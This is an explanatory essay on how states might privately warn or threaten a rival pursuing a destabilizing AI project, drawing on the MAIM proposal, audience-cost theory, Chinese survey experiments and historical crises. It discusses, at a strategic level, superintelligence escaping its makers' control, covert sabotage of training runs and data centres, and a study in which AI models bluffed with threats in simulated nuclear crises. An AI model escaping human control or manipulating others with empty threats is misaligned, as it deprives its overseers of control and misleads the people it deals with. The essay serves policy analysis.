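# Private warnings and back-channel demands to a rival pursuing a destabilizing AI project

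## What is a private warning, and what would one about an AI project try to stop?

A private warning is a message in which one government tells another, out of public view, that a specific act will bring consequences. Governments have sent such messages about missiles, nuclear programmes and arms sales, usually alongside their public diplomacy and sometimes in place of it. Since 2025 several writers on AI policy have argued that states will come to threaten a rival's most advanced AI projects in a similar way, and sabotage them if threats fail. No public record shows a government sending a private warning about an AI project, so any account of how one would work has to draw on theory, older cases and what AI companies disclose about their research.

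Suppose that an envoy reads the following to the security adviser of a rival leader:

> Your northern data centre has begun a training project in which AI systems will design their successors without human direction. We regard this as a threat to our security. Halt the project by 1 March and admit our inspectors. If it continues after that date, we will make sure that it fails.

If the envoy had stopped after the first sentence, the message would have been a notice, which reports what the sender knows and asks for nothing. A warning adds a consequence, here the promise to make the project fail. A demand states what the receiver should do (halt, admit inspectors) and need not include a threat. An ultimatum combines a demand with a deadline and a penalty, so the full message is an ultimatum. Without the date, it would be a demand with a warning. The red line is the act that the sender says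 will trigger the consequence, in this case running the project past 1 March.

Real messages rarely fit these categories neatly. A notice from a hostile power can work as a warning even if it states no threat, because the receiver can infer one. The distinctions matter most to the sender. It can wait as long as it likes after a notice, but once an ultimatum's deadline arrives, it must act or let the rival see that it did not.

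A private warning can go through a back channel, which is a confidential route between leaders or their trusted agents that bypasses ordinary diplomacy. For example, an envoy might carry a president's letter straight to another president's adviser. The same warning could instead go through ordinary diplomacy, in a confidential note that an ambassador hands to the foreign ministry.

### Preventing and stopping

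Strategists also sort threats by what the sender wants the rival to do. Deterrence means threatening a rival to keep it from starting something. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, means threatening a rival to make it stop or undo something already under way. The envoy's message is compellent because the project has begun. A threat to wreck any such project, made before the rival started one, would have been a deterrent.

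Most students of coercion think compellence is harder than deterrence. A government that has not started a project can hold off and deny that it ever planned one, and nobody can tell whether the threat made any difference. A government that halts a running project has visibly given in, at least to its own officials, and if the public finds out, it may also face an audience cost, the political damage from backing down publicly. It already has money, staff and reputations tied up in the work. It also has to wonder what the sender will demand next, having learned that threats succeed.

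Timing also favours the deterrer. A deterrent threat can stand for years, since the sender need do nothing until the rival moves. Without a deadline, the target of a compellent threat can keep delaying, but if the sender sets one, it has to act when the deadline passes. Much then depends on resolve, meaning how much harm to itself a state will accept to carry out its threat. A rival that went ahead with a project knowing that others would object has probably already judged their resolve to be weak, and the sender now has to change that judgement.

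### What makes an AI project destabilizing

A government would take on these difficulties only over a project that frightened it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible example, a bid for superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of mental work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. A destabilizing AI project, in this sense, is one that a rival fears could bring lasting dominance or escape human control.

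The main path to either outcome is what the three authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. In their example, a single AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies of it would, on paper, do the work of a million researchers who never sleep. They then assume a much smaller effect, a tenfold speedup in overall progress, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

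A rival might fear that such a project will succeed, and Hendrycks and colleagues separate two degrees of success. In the lesser one, a state gains weapons that let it subdue its adversaries, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence survives. In the greater one, which they call a strategic monopoly, nuclear deterrence fails too, perhaps because AI can locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or because missile defence starts to work. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use.

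The sender might also fear that the project will escape its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default result of a full-speed recursion, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another US nonprofit, takes the same view of any superintelligence built in the near term. A sender worried about loss of control can appeal to the receiver's own safety, since a runaway system would endanger its makers too. If the worry is domination, the sender is asking the receiver to give up an advantage, and will have to rely more on the threat or offer matching restraint.

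By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of the research at the leading American laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer) finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

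Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR studied the company for eleven weeks and found it improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of that acceleration, though the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A foreign government would know less than METR did unless it had very good intelligence on the company.

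All of this is AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from a recursion. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. But the same instalment says that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A foreign intelligence service could quote that admission in a warning.

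Laboratories are already moving gradually towards full autonomy, which makes the red line hard to place. A sender that forbids only full autonomy is still practising deterrence, but its warning may come too late. One critic thinks a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. A sender that draws the line lower, say at a given share of research done without human direction, gains time, but its threat becomes compellence because it tells the rival to reverse something that its companies do every day. The US government does not run OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could comply with a foreign demand to halt their work only by coercing them.

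### Where a warning fits among acts of sabotage

The envoy in the example did not say how the sender would make the project fail, but Hendrycks and colleagues do in their paper's best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that rivals will deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable it. They also claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and large data centres are very hard to protect. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attack by either side would destroy both. The paper also sketches an escalation ladder, which ranks coercive measures from mildest to most violent.

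| Rung, from the bottom up | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI); secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
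| Wider hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centres; threats against assets unrelated to AI |

The ladder has no rung for a spoken warning. It mentions threats only once, at the very top, and those concern things other than AI. This may be because the ladder is meant to rank hostile acts, but the rest of the proposal depends on states communicating. The authors want AI powers to make the ladder clear to one another, so that each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge (each knows it, and knows that the other knows) and nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for something larger. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections or other forms of transparency from a rival.

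MAIM arguably needs private warnings more than nuclear deterrence did. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate against an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM a state acts before it is attacked, whenever it comes to see a project as an imminent threat. That judgement is made inside a foreign government, and the people building the project can only guess at it until someone tells them.

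A warning naturally belongs after espionage and before any sabotage. Espionage has to come first because a sender must know about a project before it can object. Sabotage works badly as a first message. Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. Engineers who blame a failed run on faulty chips will repair them and try again, and their government will learn nothing about anyone's red line. Overt sabotage attracts attention, but the victim then has to work out the motive while deciding whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja treat early escalation as a message for the worst case, when all other communication has failed.

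A threat also depends on damage that the receiver can still avoid. Once the sender has wrecked a training run, the receiver can no longer save it by complying. A warning leaves the project intact and lets the sender escalate from a notice to a demand and then to an ultimatum, or drop the matter if its intelligence turns out to be wrong. Even a refusal is useful to the sender. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival dismisses demands for transparency and hardens its data centres against attack, it confirms its belligerent intentions and makes sterner measures easier to justify.

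A warning, however, gives the rival government a chance to hide the work, guard it better or speed it up, and if a training run later fails mysteriously, that government will know whom to suspect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some cyberattacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble, and a government confident in its hackers might prefer them to a warning. But these attacks would mostly delay the project. They would give the rival's leaders no new reason to abandon it, and the attacker would have to repeat them, risking discovery each time.

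Barnett and Scher call this situation "Threat of Sabotage" and think the threat alone could be enough to keep AI progress slow. Their main reservation is that the arrangement stays stable only while states can see well into one another's projects. A single warning also depends on this visibility. The envoy asked for inspectors as well as a halt because a sender that cannot check whether the work has stopped cannot tell whether its warning succeeded.

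## Why would a state threaten a rival in private?

The best-known theory of threats implies that governments should make them in public. If an envoy privately tells a rival to stop its AI project by March, and the sender does nothing when the rival ignores the deadline, only a few officials will know that the sender backed down. A president who made the same threat on television and then backed down would have to answer to voters, legislators and newspapers.

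Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built a theory on this difference between private and public threats. Any government in a dispute has reason to sound determined, whether or not it is, so a private threat looks like cheap talk, a message that carries no penalty and commits the sender to nothing. A public threat exposes the leader to an audience cost, the domestic political penalty for backing down. A leader who means to follow through will never face that penalty, but a bluffer may. The public threat is therefore a costly signal that a bluffer would find too risky to send, which gives the target more reason to believe it.

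In Fearon's model, two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses the prize and incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) works through a simple version. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose each side would lose 6 by fighting, and each week of crisis adds 2 to the first leader's audience cost and 1 to the second's. After three weeks the first leader would lose as much by retreating as by fighting, and from then on would rather fight. The second leader would take six weeks to reach that point. The second leader can foresee this and would gain nothing by letting audience costs grow for three weeks before retreating anyway, so gives in at once.

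A public threat can reveal that a leader was already determined, or it can commit a leader who was not. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies. Özyurt shows that this advantage can reverse if each government suspects the other may be a stubborn type that never backs down. In equilibrium, a flexible government with low audience costs, meaning a small domestic penalty for backing down, quits at a faster rate than one with high costs. If it has not quit after a while, its rival therefore has more reason to think it is stubborn. When the prize is small compared with the losses from war, or stubborn governments are common enough, this reputation can help a government more than high audience costs would.

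### The target's audience

In Fearon's model, both states have a domestic audience, and their leaders cannot keep a dispute private. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds that option. A challenger can accept the status quo, threaten in public or threaten in private. The target then gives in or resists, and if it resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Neither side knows exactly how willing the other is to fight. Whoever retreats after a public threat is punished at home, the challenger for bluffing or the target for surrendering to a foreigner, while either can retreat after a private threat without that punishment.

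Making a threat public makes it more credible, but it also makes it harder for the target to give in. If the challenger's audience cost, the political damage it would suffer at home for backing down, is high enough, a public threat is fully credible because the challenger would rather fight than be caught bluffing. A private threat cannot be that credible, because the target knows that some challengers are bluffing. Kurizaki's main result is that a private threat can still compel the target just as well, because a target that can give in without political damage at home needs less convincing. Secrecy is "efficient" in the sense that it lets leaders avoid a war that the dispute did not justify.

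A numerical example, much simpler than Kurizaki's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a government values its AI project at 4. If it defies a threat and the sender carries the threat out, it loses the project and suffers further damage worth 6. If it gives in, it loses the project, and if it gives in publicly, it loses another 3 through humiliation.

If the chance of punishment is *p*, a government that resists can expect 4 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p*, or 4 − 10*p*. Giving in privately leaves it with 0, which is better than resisting once *p* exceeds 40%. Giving in publicly leaves it with −3, which is better than resisting only once *p* exceeds 70%. A private threat will therefore work if the target thinks punishment is 50% likely, while a public threat will fail even if the target thinks it is 65% likely.

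| | Private threat, believed at 50% | Public threat, believed at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of resisting | −1 | −2.5 |
| Result of giving in | 0 | −3 |
| Better choice for the target | Give in | Resist |

With these numbers, going public helps the sender only if it makes the threat much more believable. If the target would put the chance of punishment at 35% after a private threat and 90% after a public one, the sender should go public. But if the target rated the humiliation at 6 or more, no public threat would work, however certain the punishment, because the target would rather take the punishment. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, suggest that Saddam Hussein, the Taliban and Slobodan Milošević all preferred fighting and losing to giving up without a fight. All three faced public demands, but these were so sweeping that the three might have rejected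 them in private too.

How much the target values the project also matters. If the project were worth 40 instead of 4, all else equal, the target would give in to a private threat only if it were more than 87% likely to be carried out, and to a public one only above 93%, so privacy would make little difference. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance will probably value the project closer to 40 than to 4, and a sender will need to make its threat either nearly certain or much more painful. A government that has begun to worry about losing control of the system will value the project less, and may welcome a chance to back down privately.

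Kurizaki illustrates the theory with the Alaska boundary dispute. The Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s made the ill-defined border between Alaska and Canada suddenly important. Britain still managed Canada's foreign relations, and in 1903 London and Washington referred the dispute to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Englishman, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt had already quietly sent troops to southern Alaska. He then let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal failed to agree, he would ask Congress for authority to mark the boundary himself. He sent one such message in a letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice visiting England, who showed it to the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain.

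Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main points, and the two Canadians refused to sign the award. Canadians were furious with Britain, but the British government could point to a judicial verdict. If Roosevelt had issued a public ultimatum, the same outcome would have looked like surrender. The case fits the theory well, but it is unclear how much the secrecy mattered, because the American legal claim was fairly strong and Britain wanted good relations with the United States so that it could move its forces elsewhere.

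### Would Beijing pay for backing down?

Kurizaki's argument depends on the target fearing its own public. American presidents have a public to fear, but China's leaders do not face competitive elections. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that autocrats can still face audience costs if people at home can punish the leader, those people dislike backing down, and foreigners can see all this. The last condition matters when an autocrat sends a threat, because the risk of punishment at home makes the threat more credible only if foreigners know about it. Kurizaki's argument can apply to an autocrat who receives a threat even if foreigners cannot see that the leader fears punishment.

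Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, tested whether Chinese citizens disapprove when their government backs down. They ran three online survey experiments with 5,375 adults. The first two, in 2014, copied an American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some read that the Chinese government had stayed out. Others read that it had threatened to intervene, or had intervened, and then backed down. The difference in disapproval between the groups measures the audience cost.

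| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China (percentage points) | Rise in disapproval, United States (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force with casualties | 13 | 32 |

An empty verbal threat thus raised disapproval almost as much in China as in the United States. But approval fell by 12 points among Americans and by only 4.3 among the Chinese respondents, which was not statistically significant. Most of the added disapproval in China came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, so the government's supporters largely stood by it. Americans punished retreat more severely once fighting had started, while the Chinese respondents were more lenient towards a government that had displayed force than towards one that had only made a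 verbal threat. Neither pattern fits Fearon's model, in which the penalty for backing down rises with every step of a crisis. Trager and Vavreck (2011) make this point in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* about Tomz's American results, in which a show of force added nothing to the penalty for backing down from a verbal threat.

Li and Chen worried that the invasion scenario suited American respondents better than Chinese ones, so in 2015 they tested a scenario in which China promised peacekeepers to the United Nations. Breaking the promise, or withdrawing the troops midway, raised disapproval by 8.7 points on average. Of the disapproving respondents who gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's reputation or credibility.

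It is less clear whether disapproval amounts to punishment. In the first experiment, about half of those who disapproved said they would forward critical posts online, another 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. Li and Chen think the government has to take this seriously because online anger can turn into street protest. Their respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than the average Chinese citizen. Communist Party members, who are closer to power, reacted less strongly to backing down than non-members (6.3 points versus 11).

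All these figures concern governments that abandon their own threats or promises, not governments that give in to someone else's threats. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) comes closer to the second case. It reports a survey experiment, run in China in 2015, that presented a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested ways for Beijing to make a concession acceptable to the public: promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation or stressing the harm war would do to the economy. Each of these might soften public opposition, but American military threats could make the public more hostile and hinder de-escalation.

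Their result supports the target's side of Kurizaki's argument. Chinese leaders seem able to explain a retreat when they can present it as their own choice or as a response to a neutral party, but not when it follows an open American threat. After a private threat, Beijing could still suspend an AI project and tell its people that the technology needed more safety testing. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include a private threat. It also doesn't cover how much party elites would mind the retreat, since they would probably hear of the threat anyway.

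Chinese leaders can also make vague public threats without committing themselves to act. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding respondents of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. A government that can satisfy its public with bluster while making concessions in private can back down more easily than a simple audience-cost model suggests.

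A threat stays private only if the target also keeps it secret, so Beijing has some say over whether it faces an audience. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that an authoritarian government takes a real risk when it lets nationalists protest against a foreign country, because protests are dangerous and hard to put down. Foreigners can read its tolerance as evidence that it will not give way. A target that receives a private threat might therefore publish it and let its people get angry, to make it harder for itself to back down.

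Some evidence suggests that public anger at home makes a state look more resolved to foreigners. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in Asia, Australia, Britain and the United States about a hypothetical crisis with China. While the crisis stayed private, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Once Chubb introduced Chinese public opinion into the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the Asian ones to raise their estimates of China's resolve. In an earlier survey for Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (2023), Vietnamese respondents tended to treat online nationalism as a bluff but took street protests more seriously.

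Audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down from a public threat, may differ less between China and the United States than their political systems suggest. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates these costs from how states behave in disputes. Democracies have higher costs on average, and a free press can raise them a great deal, but democracies facing a rival have costs roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader, such as China. Voters may give their leaders more leeway against a rival. If so, neither Washington nor Beijing could count on its own public to make its threats convincing, and both would have some reason to want a way to resolve the dispute privately.

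### Audience costs in real crises

Survey respondents may punish an imaginary leader for an empty threat because the survey has just drawn their attention to it. In a real crisis, other things compete for the public's attention. Snyder and Borghard looked at the crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies, picked those that should best suit Fearon's theory, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders usually avoided threats that would bind them, and their publics cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word.

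The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest case. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade. They then gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its troops back from the canal and admit British and French forces. Egypt refused, and the two governments bombed its airfields and landed a small force. Within a week they had declared a ceasefire under American financial pressure. Their failure to enforce the ultimatum was very public, yet 53% of Britons polled just after the ceasefire approved of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis, and in December 53% thought Britain had been right to stop. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. Most critics had disliked the use of force from the start, so they did not want to punish Eden for using too little.

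The Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81 hurt President Jimmy Carter politically. But polls show the American public turning hawkish from January 1980, months before Carter threatened military action to free the hostages. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to back his words with action. People thought he was weak and the rescue attempt had been incompetent, and they would probably have thought so even if he had made no threats. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen great-power crises and reported similarly negative findings in 2012.

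Defenders of the theory reply that such evidence is biased. If leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the costs will rarely show up in the record. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens but think the argument goes too far, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can check what followed. They also doubt that targets reason as the theory assumes. During the Suez crisis, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, watched film of a huge antiwar rally in London. He took it as a sign that Britain was divided, which made Eden's threat less credible, and he cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

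These findings weaken Fearon's argument more than Kurizaki's. If publics seldom punish empty threats, a public threat is not much more believable than a private one, so the sender loses little by threatening in private. The argument about the target holds up better, because Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour. A leader who visibly gives in to a foreign power can offend that sense of honour whether or not anyone keeps track of broken promises.

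But if people mainly care about the substance of policy, keeping the threat secret will not always be enough. In 1958, for example, India discovered that China was building a road through territory that both countries claimed, and demanded in private diplomatic notes that China withdraw. China did not. In September 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru began publishing the correspondence, and Indian opinion hardened. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose his office if he agreed to a territorial swap. The two countries went to war in 1962.

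Snyder and Borghard disagree with the view that publishing the notes trapped Nehru, since he had favoured a hard line throughout and Indians objected to losing land to a country they saw as an aggressor. On their reading, a concession would have been unpopular even if no one had seen the notes. Secrecy helps a target most when its public does not know what it has given up. A government could cancel a classified AI project without its public noticing, but it would have more trouble explaining why a famous company had stopped releasing better models.

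### What the sender gains from silence

A state may also keep a threat private because its own people would dislike it. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, according to Snyder and Borghard, President Dwight Eisenhower first hedged his public statements to keep doves on his side. When he wanted to deter China more strongly, he said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend two small islands off the Chinese coast. This caused an outcry at home and among allies, and he changed course again. A private warning would have spared him most of this. Private warnings also avoid encouraging an ally to provoke a fight because it believes its protector has promised to join in. Fearon later acknowledged this risk as one reason leaders hedge public threats.

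A state may also threaten a rival in private to keep a conflict small. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes collude to keep their clashes secret because both fear what their publics and allies would demand if they knew. His best-known example is the air war over Korea, in which Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. The Americans soon knew, but neither government told the public because Moscow did not want open war with the United States and Washington did not want Americans to call for one.

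Kurizaki's account of threats explains why a target might find it easier to comply in private. Carson's work on covert fighting suggests why the target might keep a threat secret even if it refuses to comply, since publishing it could start a round of public demands and counter-demands that neither government wanted. The same reasoning could apply if the sender carried out its threat. A government that discovered foreign sabotage in one of its data centres might keep quiet about it to avoid having to retaliate. The secrecy lasts only while both governments want to limit the conflict, because a target that has decided on a confrontation can go public at any time.

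The main drawback of secrecy is that it protects a bluffer equally well. A sender that sets a private deadline and lets it pass may never have to explain itself at home, and the target knows this when it judges the warning. In the worked example, a private threat fails as soon as the target's belief in it falls below 40%. Private threats in Kurizaki's model have only limited credibility for this reason, and the model doesn't guarantee that a particular warning will be credible enough.

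However, leaders usually leave themselves a way out of public threats too, so the contrast with private ones is easy to exaggerate. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, that found no case of a leader making a threat purely to create a new commitment. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of particular military action. A leader who has promised only grave consequences can later say he meant sanctions.

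In the Iran hostage crisis, publicity seems to have mattered less than what the United States demanded and what forces it had nearby to enforce the demand. Early on, Carter's government warned Tehran, partly in private, of extremely grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial. It also sent a carrier group as part of the largest fleet in the Indian Ocean since the Second World War. Iran toned down its rhetoric and held no trials. In April 1980, Carter publicly threatened military action if Iran did not release the hostages, and Iran kept them. The early warnings asked Iran only to refrain from harming or trying the hostages, and the fleet gave Iran a reason to believe them that did not depend on American voters.

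## Why would a rival believe a threat that nobody else hears?

A government that would never sabotage a rival's AI project can send the same private threat as one that would. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) explain the incentive to bluff in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*: a state that seems more willing to fight than it is can hold out for a better settlement.

Suppose the rival thinks that 30 out of 100 governments in the sender's position would carry out the threat. If all 100 would make the threat, hearing it leaves the rival's estimate at 30%. If something deterred half of the 70 that would be bluffing, only 65 governments would make the threat and 30 of them would mean it, so the estimate would rise to 46%. The target in the previous section's example gave in to a private threat once it thought punishment was more than 40% likely. A private threat can therefore work even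 if many senders are bluffing, as long as enough would-be bluffers stay silent.

Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, uses money to distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. A message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal, but one that is free to send and leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount. Because cheap talk can hurt the sender in this way, a sender who foresees the harm may prefer to tell the truth. For example, an airline can put some trust in a job applicant's account of how many hours he has flown, because an applicant who lies may end up having to pilot a plane he can't fly.

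Cheap talk conveys no information when every sender wants the same response and risks nothing by asking for it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for private reassurances. Honest and dishonest senders both want the receiver to cooperate, so the receiver can't tell them apart by their messages. A private threat has the same problem unless making it is riskier for a state that is bluffing than for one that would carry it out. Political scientists have proposed several risks that a bluffing state might face.

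### Being caught in a bluff

Anne Sartori argues that a rival can believe a private threat because a state caught bluffing risks not being believed next time. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models states that face one another in repeated disputes with different stakes. For a while after being caught bluffing, a state has more trouble communicating and is less likely to get what it wants. It may have to fight for things that an honest state could get by asking. States therefore have reason to admit when an issue is not worth a fight, although they will still bluff if the issue is important enough to risk exposure.

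One of her examples, recounted in Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), is the Czechoslovak crisis of 1968. President Lyndon Johnson did not commit the United States to defend Czechoslovakia against the Soviet Union, but he stressed that it would stand by West Berlin. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and made its commitment to Berlin less convincing.

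The theory depends on some delicate assumptions. In Sartori's model, a bluff reveals nothing lasting about a state, because the next dispute may matter to it much more or much less. Rivals distrust a known bluffer because each expects the others to do so. Trager notes in his 2016 survey that this distrust must also fade with time. If a state could regain its credibility only by carrying out a threat, honest signalling would break down. In the model, states with a good reputation also fight over more issues to protect it, which often makes war more likely overall.

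The historical evidence is mixed on whether a country's past behavior affects how rivals respond to it. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American crises since the Second World War and concluded that US threats did not succeed more often when the United States had followed through on earlier ones. Other statistical work finds a strong link between how a country behaved in past disputes and whether it faces new ones.

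*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar puzzle in simulated nuclear crises between AI models. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and rarely backed them up, while Claude made 34 and usually did. Opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats and take Claude's seriously. Yet GPT-5.2's threats led to de-escalation 27% of the time, and Claude's 29%. When the crises had a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and beat Claude in all three of their matches, so its record of bluffing poorly predicted how it would act under time pressure.

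Secrecy further weakens the argument that a government will avoid bluffing to protect its reputation, since a private bluff damages that reputation only with the target and anyone the target tells. If the threat is covert sabotage, even the target may not recognize a bluff, because when the deadline passes and the project continues, the sender could have tried to wreck it and failed. A government that expects the project to give its rival lasting dominance may also care little whether anyone believes its threats ten years later.

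In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) consider the case where reputations belong to leaders instead of countries. Citizens can then restore their country's credibility by replacing a leader caught bluffing, which gives leaders an extra reason to be honest. On this account, private diplomacy should work best for leaders who answer to a public. Foreign governments do seem to notice when a country breaks with a past leader. When Soviet leaders began to discredit Stalin after his death, American officials wondered whether the aim was to gain respectability abroad.

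But a new leader probably inherits much of the old one's reputation. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and one about a US-Iran conflict. Respondents judged a country's resolve by its past behaviour even if someone else had been in charge. The effect was about 50% larger if the current leader had been in charge. On these figures, replacing the leader would remove only about a third of the damage, though more in countries where the leader dominates foreign policy.

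Citizens may also care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation, as they did in research described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*. They may also never hear of a bluff made in private.

### Provoking the target

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied gently that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The exchange was private, and the reply was vague enough that Germany could have stayed out of a war without breaking its word. Even so, the Russians believed that Germany might fight, and from then on they expected it to support Austria-Hungary. One Russian diplomat wrote that his government had dropped the idea of attacking Austria because the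 German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had warned it.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that the reply was believable because it was dangerous for Germany to send. Germany had defeated France five years earlier, and both governments knew that an offended Russia might seek an alliance with France. Bismarck warned in a circular that even a tacit threat could push the tsar into alliances that would be bad for both Germany and Russia. If Germany had cared little about Austria, it would have given Russia the assurance it wanted, so its willingness to run the risk showed that it did care.

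In most earlier models, the target of a threat can only give in or stand firm. In Trager's model, the target can also prepare for war, for example by arming, mobilising or finding an ally. Preparing is expensive, but it improves the target's chances so much that the target may then attack, even if the sender was about to back down. A bluffer could thus end up in a war it would never have started.

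In Trager's worked example, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the sender would fight. A threat raises that estimate to 31%, and the absence of a threat lowers it to zero. About a third of possible targets would respond to a threat by preparing and attacking, and fear of this keeps more than half of possible senders quiet. The other two thirds give in, even though most senders who threaten are bluffing.

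The danger has to be serious but not overwhelming. Every sender will threaten if preparations would do the target no good, since bluffers then have nothing to fear, or if the target is very likely to give in. The target therefore learns most from a threat when the sender had reason to expect resistance. In Trager's example, a threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 49% if the target is tougher, but only to 26% if it is softer.

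Targets do react in the ways that Trager's theory requires. When President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, met in Vienna in June 1961, they threatened each other over Berlin. Khrushchev later approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American attention and resources elsewhere, and Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. Trager suggests that American threats in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s may partly explain when China decided to invest heavily in nuclear weapons. In 1941, Japan found American pressure to leave China so credible that it attacked Pearl Harbor.

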